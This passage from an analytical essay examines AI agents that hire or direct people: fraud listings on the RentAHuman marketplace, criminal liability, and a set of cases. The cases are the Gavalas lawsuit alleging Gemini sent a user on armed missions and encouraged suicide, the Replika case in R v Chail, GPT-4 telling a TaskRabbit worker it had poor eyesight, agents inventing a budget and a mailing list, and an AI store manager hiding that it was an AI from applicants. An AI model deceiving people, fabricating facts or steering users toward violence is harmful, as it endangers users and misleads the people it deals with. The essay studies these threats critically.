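Becher also reports 11,300 active listings for about 590,000 workers. The 11,300 is probably the number of places, meaning the total number of workers wanted across all listings, so one request for 500 people to follow a social media account would add 500. In February the home page showed 12,049 "total bounties", which is exactly the number of places in the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded.

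WIRED reporter Reece Rogers tried to find work on the site and earned nothing, according to his article in Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). No agent contacted him, even though he asked for only $5 an hour. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, he then applied for jobs himself, and an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a startup. When he hesitated, Adi sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then an e-mail. The messages took Adi's operators almost no effort to send, but they put Rogers off. He also came to suspect that human founders were micromanaging the supposedly autonomous agents to promote their companies.

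Some of the site's early income may have come from people looking for work. Liteplo claims in *RentAHuman*, a page on the company by the startup investor Y Combinator, that it reached $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. Commission on one-off jobs wouldn't normally count as recurring, but RentAHuman also sells a $9.99 monthly subscription for verified accounts. If all the recurring revenue came from subscriptions, the site had about 2,000 subscribers.

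### The listings in February 2026

Mehta and Deshkumar's 303 listings cover the site's first three weeks. Two coders read each one separately and decided whether it was relevant to security. They then sorted the relevant ones into six classes of abuse:

| Class | Listings | Median price | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening e-mail accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as someone else |
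| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Photographing a glacier, with location data |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Getting past an identity check |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

According to the study's abstract, all six kinds of abuse were available for a median of $25 per worker. But $25 is the median for all listings, including harmless ones, after excluding two joke listings priced at about a million dollars. Four of the six kinds of abuse had a median of $13 or less.

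None of the classes involves violence, and most of the abuse is fraud that someone could commit at a desk. Over 90% of the listings allowed remote work. According to the study, 14 listings, or 8.3%, required someone to be physically present, but 8.3% of 303 is 25.

Most of the 12 listings in the reconnaissance class were less sinister than the label suggests. Seven were for phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours, one was for the glacier photo, and another was for bringing a man a soft drink. Mehta and Deshkumar worry that someone could use the same method to find out whether a particular person is at work. One listing was already worrying in itself, because the task was to find a named individual in San Francisco and make contact in person.

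Abuse of this kind is also older than AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found it in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where people hire other people.

The application counts are the most useful numbers for a threat model, because the cases in earlier sections give little evidence of how many people agree when a stranger asks. A listing for bulk e-mail accounts had 841 views and 87 applications, or about one application for every ten views. The site average was about one for every 19, based on the study's table, which adds up to 29,953 applications, although the text gives 50,953. The request for help with login codes drew 79 applications. The listings' dubious purpose clearly didn't deter everyone, though some applicants may not have understood what they were applying for, and an application doesn't show that someone would do the job.

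Few of these applications led to a hire. According to the study's table, hirers had filled 0.8% of places. The text reports that 295 of the 303 listings were at least partly filled, which can't be right because 168 were still open. If 295 is instead the number of filled places, the rate is 2.4%. Both rates are low partly because a few listings offered hundreds of places. Hirers had assigned 39 listings to someone and partly filled another nine, together 16% of all listings. This figure is more relevant to a handler who needs only one person.

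Workers also risked not being paid. One researcher applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot, but never heard back. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no places filled. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that hirers were systematically getting free work out of applicants. One test is weak evidence for this, and a hirer who gave up on a listing might also mark it as completed.

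### Who was behind the listings

Ninety-nine of the 303 listings came through software, 52 by API and 47 by MCP. The researchers could tell because the site gives each account an identifier that depends on how it logs in.

A listing posted through a software channel didn't necessarily come from an autonomous agent. A person can write a short program that posts 20 listings, or can approve every message an agent sends. An agent can also use a browser, which makes it look like a person. Mehta and Deshkumar call 99 a lower bound on automated posting, but the number of listings from autonomous agents could be higher or lower than that.

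They also found signs of automation. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, and many listings had nearly identical titles. A few gave workers an address for sending results that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake a program would make more easily than a person. These signs make it unlikely that somebody typed each listing by hand, but an ordinary program without AI would leave the same traces.

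Workers had even less information for judging whether a listing came from a human or an AI agent. The site labelled 300 of the 303 listings as coming from a human, including all 99 that came through software.

The study describes three kinds of adversary. The researchers directly observed the first, a person who uses the site for abuse. An order for 100 accounts with shared passwords, for example, is strong evidence of such intent. They saw no cases of another kind, a hijacked agent, but inferred the threat because an agent vulnerable to prompt injection could also post listings.

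They describe the third, an autonomous agent with misaligned goals, as "partially observed", based on two accounts. "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant, posted seven software and design tasks. "Clawdia" posted the request for the soft drink, to be delivered to the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. That listing, which Krook quotes, begins "My human David needs someone to meet him", so David was presumably expecting the drink. Neither account shows an agent doing something its user didn't want, so they are evidence that agents hire people, but not that misaligned agents do. Like the hijacked agent, the misaligned agent is a possibility that nobody has yet seen on the site.

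### Testing the screening rules

Mehta and Deshkumar found no sign that RentAHuman was moderating its listings, so they tested whether seven simple rules could have caught the abuse. Six check for telltale content, such as requests to create accounts or to continue the conversation elsewhere, and the seventh checks for many places at a low price. Together the rules flagged 52 listings. The researchers counted 51 as abuse and one as a false positive, though they did not count obvious tests and spam as false positives.

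This was an easy test because the researchers had already read every listing in it when they wrote the rules, so they could choose words they knew were there. They present writing the rules after labelling the listings as a safeguard against circularity, and this order did keep the rules from influencing most of the labels. But when the rules flagged two borderline listings, the researchers looked at them again and decided that both were abuse.

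The totals don't match either. The six classes add up to 35 listings, or perhaps 33, since two may appear twice, so at least 16 of the 51 supposedly abusive listings have no class. Some of these come from the rule about many places at a low price. That rule has 34 correct flags, but at most 30 of the classified listings can have offered more than one place, because those for impersonation and login codes never did. The unclassified listings may have been abusive, but the study doesn't describe how. If only the 35 classified listings were abusive, at least 17 of the 52 flags, or about a third, were false alarms.

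The study also says that every abusive listing triggered at least one rule. It is hard to see which rule the soft drink triggered.

The agreement between the coders is also weaker than it looks. The study reports a score of 0.86 for the first round of labelling, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But it also reports 24 disagreements in 303 listings, which means the score can't be above about 0.84. If a sixth of the listings were abusive, it would be about 0.72, which is still respectable.

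YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, gave keyword rules a harder test on the same marketplace. The rules were meant to detect what a listing demanded of the worker, not whether it was abusive. Coders read 779 task listings from 31 May without seeing what the rules had matched. The rules found 82% of the listings that required physical action, but more than a quarter of their matches for that category were wrong. They found only 10% of the listings that asked for proof of identity and 14% of those that involved repeated checks.

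Keyword rules evidently work when people describe a task in predictable words. Mehta and Deshkumar's account-creation rule flagged eight listings, all of them abusive, so similar rules would probably have caught the crudest fraud. They would be much less effective against a handler who splits up a task or lies about it. The woman who carried the bomb in Mykolaiv thought she was delivering money, so a listing for her job would have looked like one for any other delivery.

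The discrepancies don't affect the study's simplest findings. Openly fraudulent listings stayed up on a public website, dozens of people applied for some of them, and about a third of all listings were posted through software.

### What has changed since February

The labels have improved somewhat. None of the February listings carried an agent or bot label, but 71 listings (about 9%) in YeckehZaare's May sample did. Mehta and Deshkumar had called for accurate labels, but it isn't clear whether the site introduced the new ones or the posters chose them. YeckehZaare warns that a label doesn't prove an AI acted independently.

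Of the listings with an agent or bot label, 75% were for physical action, compared with 45% of those with a human label. The difference is consistent with agents hiring people mainly for things they can't do themselves. But the agent and bot listings came from only 20 names, and 30 of the 72 (one was on another site) were for research fieldwork. YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis to test on new data.

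In May, 48.5% of the listings involved physical action. In February, fewer than one in ten required someone to be at a particular place. These figures can't show a trend because a "remote" job can still involve physical action, such as taking a photo, that someone could do anywhere. More than half of the May listings had already been cancelled. Two competing sites had even fewer listings. YeckehZaare found one on the first and none on the second, and four in total when he checked again in August.

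Changes to RentAHuman's home page suggest that the company wants more human customers. In March the page read "AI needs your body". By December it opened with "Your next task, handled", offered sign campaigns, user tests and design comparisons, and suggested that customers choose a worker themselves or let an AI agent do it.

According to the May documentation, when a job is offered to a specific person, the worker gets the money automatically if the hirer does nothing after the deadline. This protects workers a hirer has accepted, but not applicants who do the work while applying. It is unclear from these changes whether RentAHuman now screens listings for abuse. The dispute process checks only the quality of the work, not its legality.

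### When the worker doesn't know

A worker on such a site who unknowingly helps with a crime may be an innocent agent under English law, which Krook mainly discusses. An innocent agent is a person whom someone else uses, without their knowledge, to commit a crime. ("Agent" here means the human, not the AI.) In an old case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. She did not know about the poison, so the court convicted only Saunders of murder.

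Under this principle, the person who arranged the act is guilty instead of the person who performed it. If an AI agent arranged it, no one is clearly guilty, because software isn't a legal person and can't form criminal intent, and its user may not have intended a crime. Krook calls this a responsibility gap.

A worker can be guilty of assisting a crime only if they know its essential facts. But if a worker suspects the truth and deliberately avoids asking, a court may treat them as if they knew.

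Krook sets out to describe three scenarios. In one, a user tells an agent to make lots of money. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to register the company and organise the meetings. The user didn't intend a crime, and the developer didn't foresee it.

In another, nobody can identify the user, so a court can't tell whether the agent was following orders or had gone beyond them. The worker may be the only person the police can find, and Krook warns that the police would have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible. RentAHuman's easy registration makes this more plausible, although a payment through the checkout page would usually give investigators a lead.

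The last scenario involves a team of agents that pass tasks to one another and then to people, so there may be no human who knows the whole plan. Krook also considers two scenarios that the introduction doesn't mention. In one, a group of users directs the agent. In the other, a single user deliberately orders a crime, which is the easy case because the user is guilty.

He then counts outcomes for four parties (the user, AI agent, developer and worker) in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 outcomes, he finds clear liability in one, possible liability in ten and none in nine. This count overstates the gap in liability. The AI agent can never be liable, which accounts for five of the nine, and only one party has to be liable for someone to answer for a crime. The real gap is the case in which the user meant no harm, the developer took reasonable care and the worker knew nothing.

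Victims may have other ways to get compensation, though these don't lead to criminal convictions. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the European Union's revised product liability rules, which member states must adopt by December 2026, cover software and AI systems. A producer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it was not at fault, including a defect that arises as the system learns after its release. If the producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

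### Should workers be liable anyway?

Krook proposes reforms for everyone involved except the AI agent. He thinks punishing the agent would be pointless because a user could start another copy. He would make it a crime for users to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. He also suggests a rule like Britain's Animals Act, under which the keeper of an animal known to be dangerous is liable for the harm it does. For developers, he suggests judging a company's intentions by its systems and policies, so that prosecutors don't have to find one guilty manager. He also proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness, for large-scale harm to society.

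In his introduction and conclusion, he proposes strict liability for workers as well, for risks that are common knowledge. But in his section on workers, he argues for a milder rule that keeps the requirement that they know what they are involved in, and he suggests that courts may come to expect reasonable care from anyone who takes orders from an AI agent. These proposals conflict, because strict liability, where it applied, would abolish the innocent agent's defence.

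Krook argues that strict liability makes people more vigilant, citing chemical manufacturing as an example. A chemical company controls its own plant, can test for leaks and can buy insurance, but a worker on a $25 errand sees only one piece of a plan that somebody else designed. If Loletha Hall, the Uber driver in Ohio, had survived, strict liability could have made her guilty of a fraud she knew nothing about.

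Strict liability could also make crimes harder to solve. Police want to hear from workers who realise halfway through what a job is for, but reporting it could mean confessing to a crime. Handlers could exploit that risk. One in the Kyiv region already got teenagers to commit sabotage by threatening to have them charged as accomplices.

Krook's proposed duty of reasonable care is better than his strict liability rule, even if that rule is limited to common knowledge. His example is a worker who accepts a huge transfer of money without asking questions. Most people know that this is risky, so the worker has been careless and would already be liable under a duty of reasonable care. Strict liability would only add punishment for people who were careful and still got fooled.

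The marketplace is better placed than any worker to notice a pattern. If an account posts five errands that make sense only as parts of a crime, the site has records of all five, while each worker has seen only one. Krook makes no separate proposal for the marketplace, but Mehta and Deshkumar propose human approval for risky listings, warnings to workers about suspicious kinds of job, and limits on how fast one account can post.

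## Chatbots accused of encouraging or directing violence

The AI agents seen on RentAHuman offered money for errands, and none is known to have sent anyone to hurt people. A lawsuit filed in March 2026 alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, sent Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, on violent missions without paying him. His father, Joel, brought the case, *Gavalas v. Google*, in a federal court in California after Jonathan died by suicide in October 2025. Most of what the public knows about Jonathan's conversations with Gemini comes from the complaint, whose account Google disputes.

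### What the complaint alleges

Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel plans. He was going through a divorce and faced a domestic violence charge, to which he had pleaded not guilty. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, sees the divorce as one reason the conversations became more intimate (Chow, 2026, *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real*).

On 12 August Gavalas started talking to Gemini through its voice feature. According to the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, Google gave Gemini a memory of past conversations the next day, and Gavalas soon upgraded to a $250-a-month subscription. The complaint alleges Gemini then adopted a persona he hadn't asked for and spoke to him as if they were deeply in love. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports that Gemini also allegedly talked as though it could influence real-world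 events, such as by deflecting asteroids from the Earth.

According to the complaint, Gemini convinced Gavalas that it was conscious and held captive, and that he had to free it. It allegedly told him that federal agents were watching him, that his father was a foreign intelligence asset and that he should buy weapons illegally.

On 29 September Gavalas, armed with knives, drove about 90 minutes to a storage site near Miami International Airport. Gemini had allegedly told him to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot and stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy the truck and leave no witnesses. No truck came, so he went home. On 1 October Gemini allegedly sent him back to the site for a medical mannequin that it called its body. He tried to get in, but this mission failed too.

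He died the next day. The complaint alleges that Gemini had encouraged him to kill himself so that they could be together, and that it kept encouraging him after he wrote that he was terrified.

### Google's reply and the state of the case

Google says the conversations were part of a long fantasy role play. It also says it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that Gemini told Gavalas many times that it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline. It concedes that its models are "not perfect".

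According to the complaint, Gavalas asked Gemini in August whether they were role-playing. Gemini allegedly said no and called the question a "classic dissociation response". Both sides could be partly right, since the conversation may have begun as a game and Gemini may have denied it in character. But in that case, Gemini would have given a false answer to a sincere question.

The reminders that Gemini was an AI are a weaker defence than they sound, because Gavalas allegedly believed that an AI was conscious and loved him, and the reminders don't contradict that. The hotline referrals matter more, but they wouldn't have been much of a safeguard if Gemini then gave him another mission.

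The complaint also alleges that Gavalas's messages about violence and self-harm set off 38 "sensitive query" flags inside Google within five weeks, and that Google never restricted his account. Edelson said it wasn't clear whether human reviewers had ever seen the most alarming conversations (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*). The number of flags alone doesn't establish what Google knew, because an automatic filter can flag a line from a story as easily as a real plan. It would help to know which messages set off the flags, and whether any came before the drive to Miami.

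In May 2026, Google asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that a chatbot's changing outputs aren't suitable targets for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In July, Google added that the First Amendment's free-speech protections cover the use of tools like Gemini, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026). The judge had not ruled on the motion at that point.

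Reuters' *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide* (2025) reports that a judge had rejected a similar free-speech defence at an early stage and let a Florida mother sue Google and the chatbot company Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide.

A ruling on Google's motion wouldn't establish what Gemini did. Judges deciding such a motion generally assume the alleged facts are true and consider only whether they would support a legal claim. Testing the allegations would require evidence from both sides, including the full conversations. A settlement could keep the conversations private, and in January 2026 Google settled with several families who had sued it and Character.AI over harm to minors.

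### How the alleged conduct fits the five stages

Gavalas came to Gemini himself, looking for a shopping assistant. Yazdani in Hyderabad and Earl in Leicester also made the first approach, but they were looking for the Islamic State and the Wagner Group. If the complaint is right, Gavalas became willing to commit violence during his conversations with Gemini, whereas the Islamic State's planners mostly worked with people who were already willing.

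Gavalas cooperated out of emotional attachment, not for pay. The only known payments were from him to Google. Attachment has some advantages for a handler. The London arsonists complained about their fee within hours, but someone who believes he is rescuing a partner has no fee to dispute and may also stop listening to other people. Gavalas worked with his father, who was well placed to notice that something was wrong, and Gemini allegedly told Gavalas to cut off contact with him. Johannes Natland had no such attachment to Foxtrot, and he boasted to his friends.

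Attachment takes longer than money to influence someone, though. Natland joined a murder plot within minutes of hearing the price, while Gavalas had been talking to Gemini for well over a month before the first mission. Attachment also presumably works on far fewer people than money does.

The instructions allegedly included real company names and a real address, so Gavalas could act on them even though the robot was fictional. In the terminology used for human handlers, he was a witting proxy because he had allegedly read that there should be no witnesses. But he was deceived about almost everything else, including what he was talking to and the reason for the attack.

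A human handler checks the result, but Gemini had only what Gavalas told or sent it, and it allegedly invented the rest. When he sent a photo of a car's licence plate, it replied, "Plate received. Running it now", and then told him that the car belonged to the agents who were following him. Nothing reported about the case suggests that Gemini could look up a registration. When the truck failed to appear, which should have made Gavalas doubt the story, Gemini allegedly blamed government surveillance, giving him another reason to believe he had enemies.

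The only reward was the promise of being together. Gavalas's death, unlike those of the couriers in Ukraine, benefited nobody.

### Why this doesn't show that Gemini had a plan

The missions couldn't have achieved anything, because there was apparently no robot to intercept. A handler who wanted to cause damage would have chosen a target that existed. The instructions don't fit together well either. If Gemini wanted the robot as a body, it made little sense to destroy the truck carrying it. (News reports differ on whether Gavalas was supposed to seize the robot or destroy it.)

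This isn't conclusive, since a system could pursue a real aim incompetently. But a simpler explanation is that Gemini, like any language model, was writing a plausible continuation of the conversation. The conversation had become a thriller about a captive AI and the man who must rescue it, so a plausible continuation included orders to the man. Gemini might have written much the same lines for a novelist.

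The family blames Google for a product that allegedly puts following instructions and staying in character ahead of safety. Joseph Miller, who directs the campaign group PauseAI UK, told Chow that the case reflects "a fundamental alignment problem". That is fair in the broad sense that Google didn't intend Gemini to behave as alleged. But neither the family's case nor the alleged conduct requires Gemini to have had aims of its own, so the conduct fits the wider category of unsafe agent behaviour in *JANUS* better than misalignment in the narrow sense.

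The allegations still matter for the takeover arguments. If they are true, a model with no plan got an armed man to drive to a real place twice in three days. A model with a plan could use the same methods and pick a real target. Nobody knows whether Gavalas would have attacked anyone if a truck had come.

### The Replika companion in R v Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, police found Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told them he wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth II. *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years* (Lee, 2023) reports that he had climbed in with a nylon rope and spent about two hours there. He had told Sarai, a "girlfriend" he had created on the AI companion app Replika, about his plan.

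Krook quotes some of the messages. When Chail said he was an assassin, Sarai replied, "I'm impressed." When he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it told him, "That's very wise." He later doubted that he could get into the castle, and Sarai told him he could.

Chail had chosen the target, date and method himself, and none of these replies supplied any of them. According to BreakingNews.ie, he wrote in a journal that if he couldn't reach the Queen he would "go for" the "prince", apparently meaning the future King Charles. Sarai's replies expressed approval of a plan Chail already had, whereas Gemini allegedly supplied most of its user's plan.

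In October 2023 the judge sentenced Chail to nine years in custody and five more on licence. Krook writes that Chail had a mental illness and that the judge found Sarai's encouragement to be part of the reason he committed the crime. This leaves open whether Chail would have gone ahead without Sarai. Krook's summary also has at least one mistake, since it places the break-in at Buckingham Palace instead of Windsor Castle.

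Under English law, a person who intentionally encourages a crime, even slightly, is an accessory and can be convicted as if they had committed it. Krook cites a 1997 appeal in which the court considered a man who hears that someone intends to kill his wife and answers "oh goody", which would be enough encouragement. So a human who had sent Sarai's messages intending to encourage Chail would probably have been guilty too.

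This legal test is too broad to help much in judging what an AI handler could do. Under it, a few approving words and a detailed set of orders count as the same kind of offence, but only the orders would let a handler get people to do something they hadn't already planned.

### Leading and following

A model leads if it is the first to introduce the enemy, the target or the idea of violence, and follows if it agrees with what the user brings up. Sarai followed. According to the complaint, Gemini led almost entirely, but some of the published details suggest that Gavalas contributed more than the complaint implies.

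He named the persona Xia, according to The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit*. Edelson says the user kept asking whether it was sentient before he became convinced that it was. After he sent the photo of the licence plate, Gemini allegedly wrote, "Your instincts were correct", which suggests that he had already said he was suspicious of the car. The complaint's criticism of the design is also ambiguous, because a model that prioritises following instructions tends to follow the user's lead.

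The user and the chatbot may well have built the story in turns. For example, a user worries about a parked car, the chatbot confirms the worry with an invented detail, and the user then worries about that detail too. Over a few weeks, small additions like these could produce a story very different from anything the user would have imagined alone.

A second lawsuit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut in 2025. O'Brien reports that the suit alleges ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her.

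The most informative exchanges are those in which the user hesitates, because a model that only mirrors its user should mirror his doubts too. Gavalas allegedly expressed doubt at least twice, once when he asked about role play and again when he said he was afraid to die, and Gemini allegedly overrode his doubts both times. If the quotations represent the conversation fairly, these exchanges are the best evidence that Gemini led Gavalas rather than only mirroring him.

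They still wouldn't prove that it had an aim. A model responds to the whole conversation, and one doubtful message may have little effect after weeks of shared fantasy. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American policy group, told Chow that safeguards seem to become more fragile as conversations get longer. She also pointed to Gemini's new memory, which had become automatic and persistent that August.

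### What full logs and experiments could show

The Miami Herald notes that the lawsuit doesn't provide full transcripts or context. Lawyers tend to quote the worst lines, and an order from Gemini looks very different if the user had just asked for one. Google's lawyers could also quote selectively, by choosing the messages in which Gemini referred the user to a hotline.

Before the events, Chail was already ill, and Gavalas had a failing marriage, a criminal charge and an unpaid mortgage. Edelson says, however, that Gavalas had no history of mental illness. Because both men were already in serious trouble, their cases are weak evidence of how most users would respond to the same messages.

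Nobody knows how common such cases are, because lawsuits, like arrests, capture only some of them. No one was hurt on the 29 September trip, and the public learned of it only because Gavalas later died and his father sued.

Full logs would settle much of the argument about Gavalas. For each part of the story, such as the conscious AI, the agents, the robot and the storage site, a reader could see whether Gavalas or Gemini mentioned it first and how the other responded. The logs would need to include the voice conversations and whatever Gemini had stored in its memory.

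Researchers could also replay the conversation up to just before the first mission and have the same version of Gemini continue it 100 times. If 90 of the continuations contained a mission, the conversation had made one very likely. If only two did, the mission Gavalas received was a rare outcome. They could then replace his suspicious messages with neutral ones and repeat the test. If missions kept appearing, Gemini would be supplying them. Repeating the test without the stored memories would show whether Bogen is right to suspect the memory feature.

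Researchers could test whether other users are at risk by having models talk to simulated users, some with delusions and some without, and counting how often the model is the first to bring up violence. Miller says that nobody yet tests whether models spontaneously talk users into delusions, because doing so is extremely difficult. Simulated users also can't show whether a real person would act on a model's instructions. Researchers could calculate how often people do so only from the companies' own records, by comparing the number of users whom a model told to do something dangerous with the number who then reported doing it.

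Evidence that a model was pursuing an aim would have to come from many conversations. If a model sent users with different fantasies to the same real building, or gave such orders only when its context suggested that nobody at Google was reading, role play would not explain it well. The reports about Gemini describe nothing like that.

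## AI agents that have hired or managed people in tests

In the Gavalas case, the public has seen only the messages that lawyers chose to quote. Tests of AI agents can provide a fuller record, because the testers can publish what the model wrote and how they helped it.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known test became public in 2023, when OpenAI released its model GPT-4. In the short version, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out) and told him it had poor eyesight. *The TaskRabbit example*, a step-by-step account by ARC Evals, which ran the test, describes more human involvement than the short version does.

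In the prompt, researchers told GPT-4 that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and that it should hire a human to create the account. The idea of using a person therefore came from the researchers. They also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no browser, so it wrote out commands, and a researcher did the clicking and typing and described each page to it in text.

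Within that set-up, GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20, picked a worker from the list and answered his question about the account on its own. The worker finished the account about 15 minutes after saying hello. GPT-4 then tried to log in and encountered another CAPTCHA. It proposed giving the puzzle to a second copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either. The researcher then deleted GPT-4's reasoning and wrote in its place that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

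GPT-4 followed the hint and sent the worker a screenshot, and he solved the puzzle. When another puzzle appeared, he asked, apparently as a joke, whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should hide that it was one and make up an excuse, and it told him it had a vision impairment. It came up with this excuse itself, although the false name in the prompt had already set it up to pose as a person. The worker accepted the excuse and sent the answer five minutes later. GPT-4 gave him five stars and a 10% tip, but the CAPTCHA had expired by then. The researcher ended the test, and GPT-4 never got into the account.

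The job took a few minutes at a computer and involved no physical errand, so the worker wasn't a human proxy. The test also used an early version of the method, in which ARC Evals (now METR) let researchers help with obstacles that seemed trivial because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond those of the models of the time. METR dropped this kind of help in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), where researchers stepped in only to get past a model's refusals.

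### Volunteers for the AI Village

Two years later, agents could operate a computer themselves. In the AI Village, a public experiment, several of them share a group chat and work towards a common goal for about two hours a day. In May 2025 four agents decided to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. On 18 June, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. (AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* gives about 25.)

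The agents almost had no event. OpenAI's o3, which was in charge of finding a venue, invented a budget and sent one email to a venue in 26 days. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 negotiated with a venue, then learned that it cost $7,500. The agents had no money, so around day 20 the organisers told them to give up and choose a park. o3 also invented a mailing list of 93 people. All four agents spent four days looking for it, even though several humans told them it had never existed.

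The organisers provided someone to livestream the event, but left the agents to find a host. Sonnet asked on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered. Schiavo's *PRIMARY HOPE* reproduces the emails she sent the day before, when she was still waiting for instructions. No confirmation came, so she picked a spot in the park herself. At 6:08 p.m., 22 minutes before she had said she would be there, she received the slides with the story and a QR code that didn't work.

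Schiavo wanted the event to happen and made up for what the agents forgot. A stranger paid $20 to do the same job might not have shown up.

The Village later used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to try to get a park cleaned. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports 13 sign-ups in five days, ten for a park in the Bronx and three for Dolores Park. The agents' documents for the Bronx gave the address of a different park three miles away, and the agents didn't notice until the fourth day. An outside volunteer called Alice promoted the project on Tumblr and brought a group of four. She also cleaned a park in Philadelphia on her own initiative, which became the project's first documented clean-up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary, which ends before the Saturday when the Bronx volunteers were due to meet, so the 13 sign-ups do not show how much work was done.

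The agents had also formally requested human helpers at both parks, but nobody responded. The people who helped had come across the project on social media and liked it. Some of them, and some of the crowd in Dolores Park, probably liked it because AI agents were behind it. An AI handler that had to hide its purpose would benefit much less from being a novelty.

### Two businesses with AI managers

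Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests AI agents by having them run real businesses. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in the city and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, with instructions to open a store and make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff.

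Andon Market opened on 1 April 2026. By September it had about $60,000 left, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), and its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. At that rate, the money will run out well before the lease ends.

Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It didn't always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked, because it thought disclosure would "likely deter good applicants". At the Andon Café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona said in the first line of its advertisement that it was an AI. About 30 people applied, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Mona passed over people with PhDs and chose Kajetan Grzelczak, who had four years' experience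 of making coffee. Mona still had enough applicants to choose from, although one advertisement can't show how many people the disclosure put off.

Fortune (2026) describes the café's hiring as autonomous from the listing to the job offer. But Andon Labs formally employs the workers at Andon Market and guarantees their pay, whereas the London arsonists had no such guarantee from their handlers. These trials therefore can't show whether people would take a months-long job from an agent with no company behind it.

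News outlets reported in August 2026 that Luna had dismissed an employee. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presented the case as an early glimpse of life with an AI boss. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna then recommended a formal warning and agreed to a dismissal only after more prompting. Humans at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

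Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna was lenient in other ways too. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that Luna granted days off even when this meant closing the store, and offered to lend an employee money. An employee told Pirate Wires (*The First Human Fired by AI*, 2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity".

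Luna can watch the shop through security cameras, an advantage most of the human handlers in earlier sections lacked, but it sometimes misinterprets what they show. It repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk, Felix Carson, to pick it up. Carson also told IEEE Spectrum that he sometimes ignores instructions to check something in the back, because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. His judgement was probably better than Luna's, though he still called it a "decent manager". These failures are tolerable in a shop, but they would matter more if an agent had to keep its recruits' work secret. Luna needed a reminder to act on an employee who was late for three shifts out of four, so it seems unlikely that such an agent would notice a recruit talking to the police.

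Mona, the AI agent at the café, started on Google's Gemini, and Andon Labs later moved it to OpenAI's GPT 5.5 to compare the two. Grzelczak noticed that the earlier Mona was relaxed about most things, while the later one counted stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. So a worker can sometimes tell when the AI behind the messages has changed, although a screen by the door also showed the model's name.

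By June the café had 18,486 kronor left of its starting 300,000 (about $28,000). A month earlier, AP's *The barista is human* (2026) had reported sales of just over $5,700. Mona booked an event for 150 people and forgot to tell the staff. It also arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver couldn't get in. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode.

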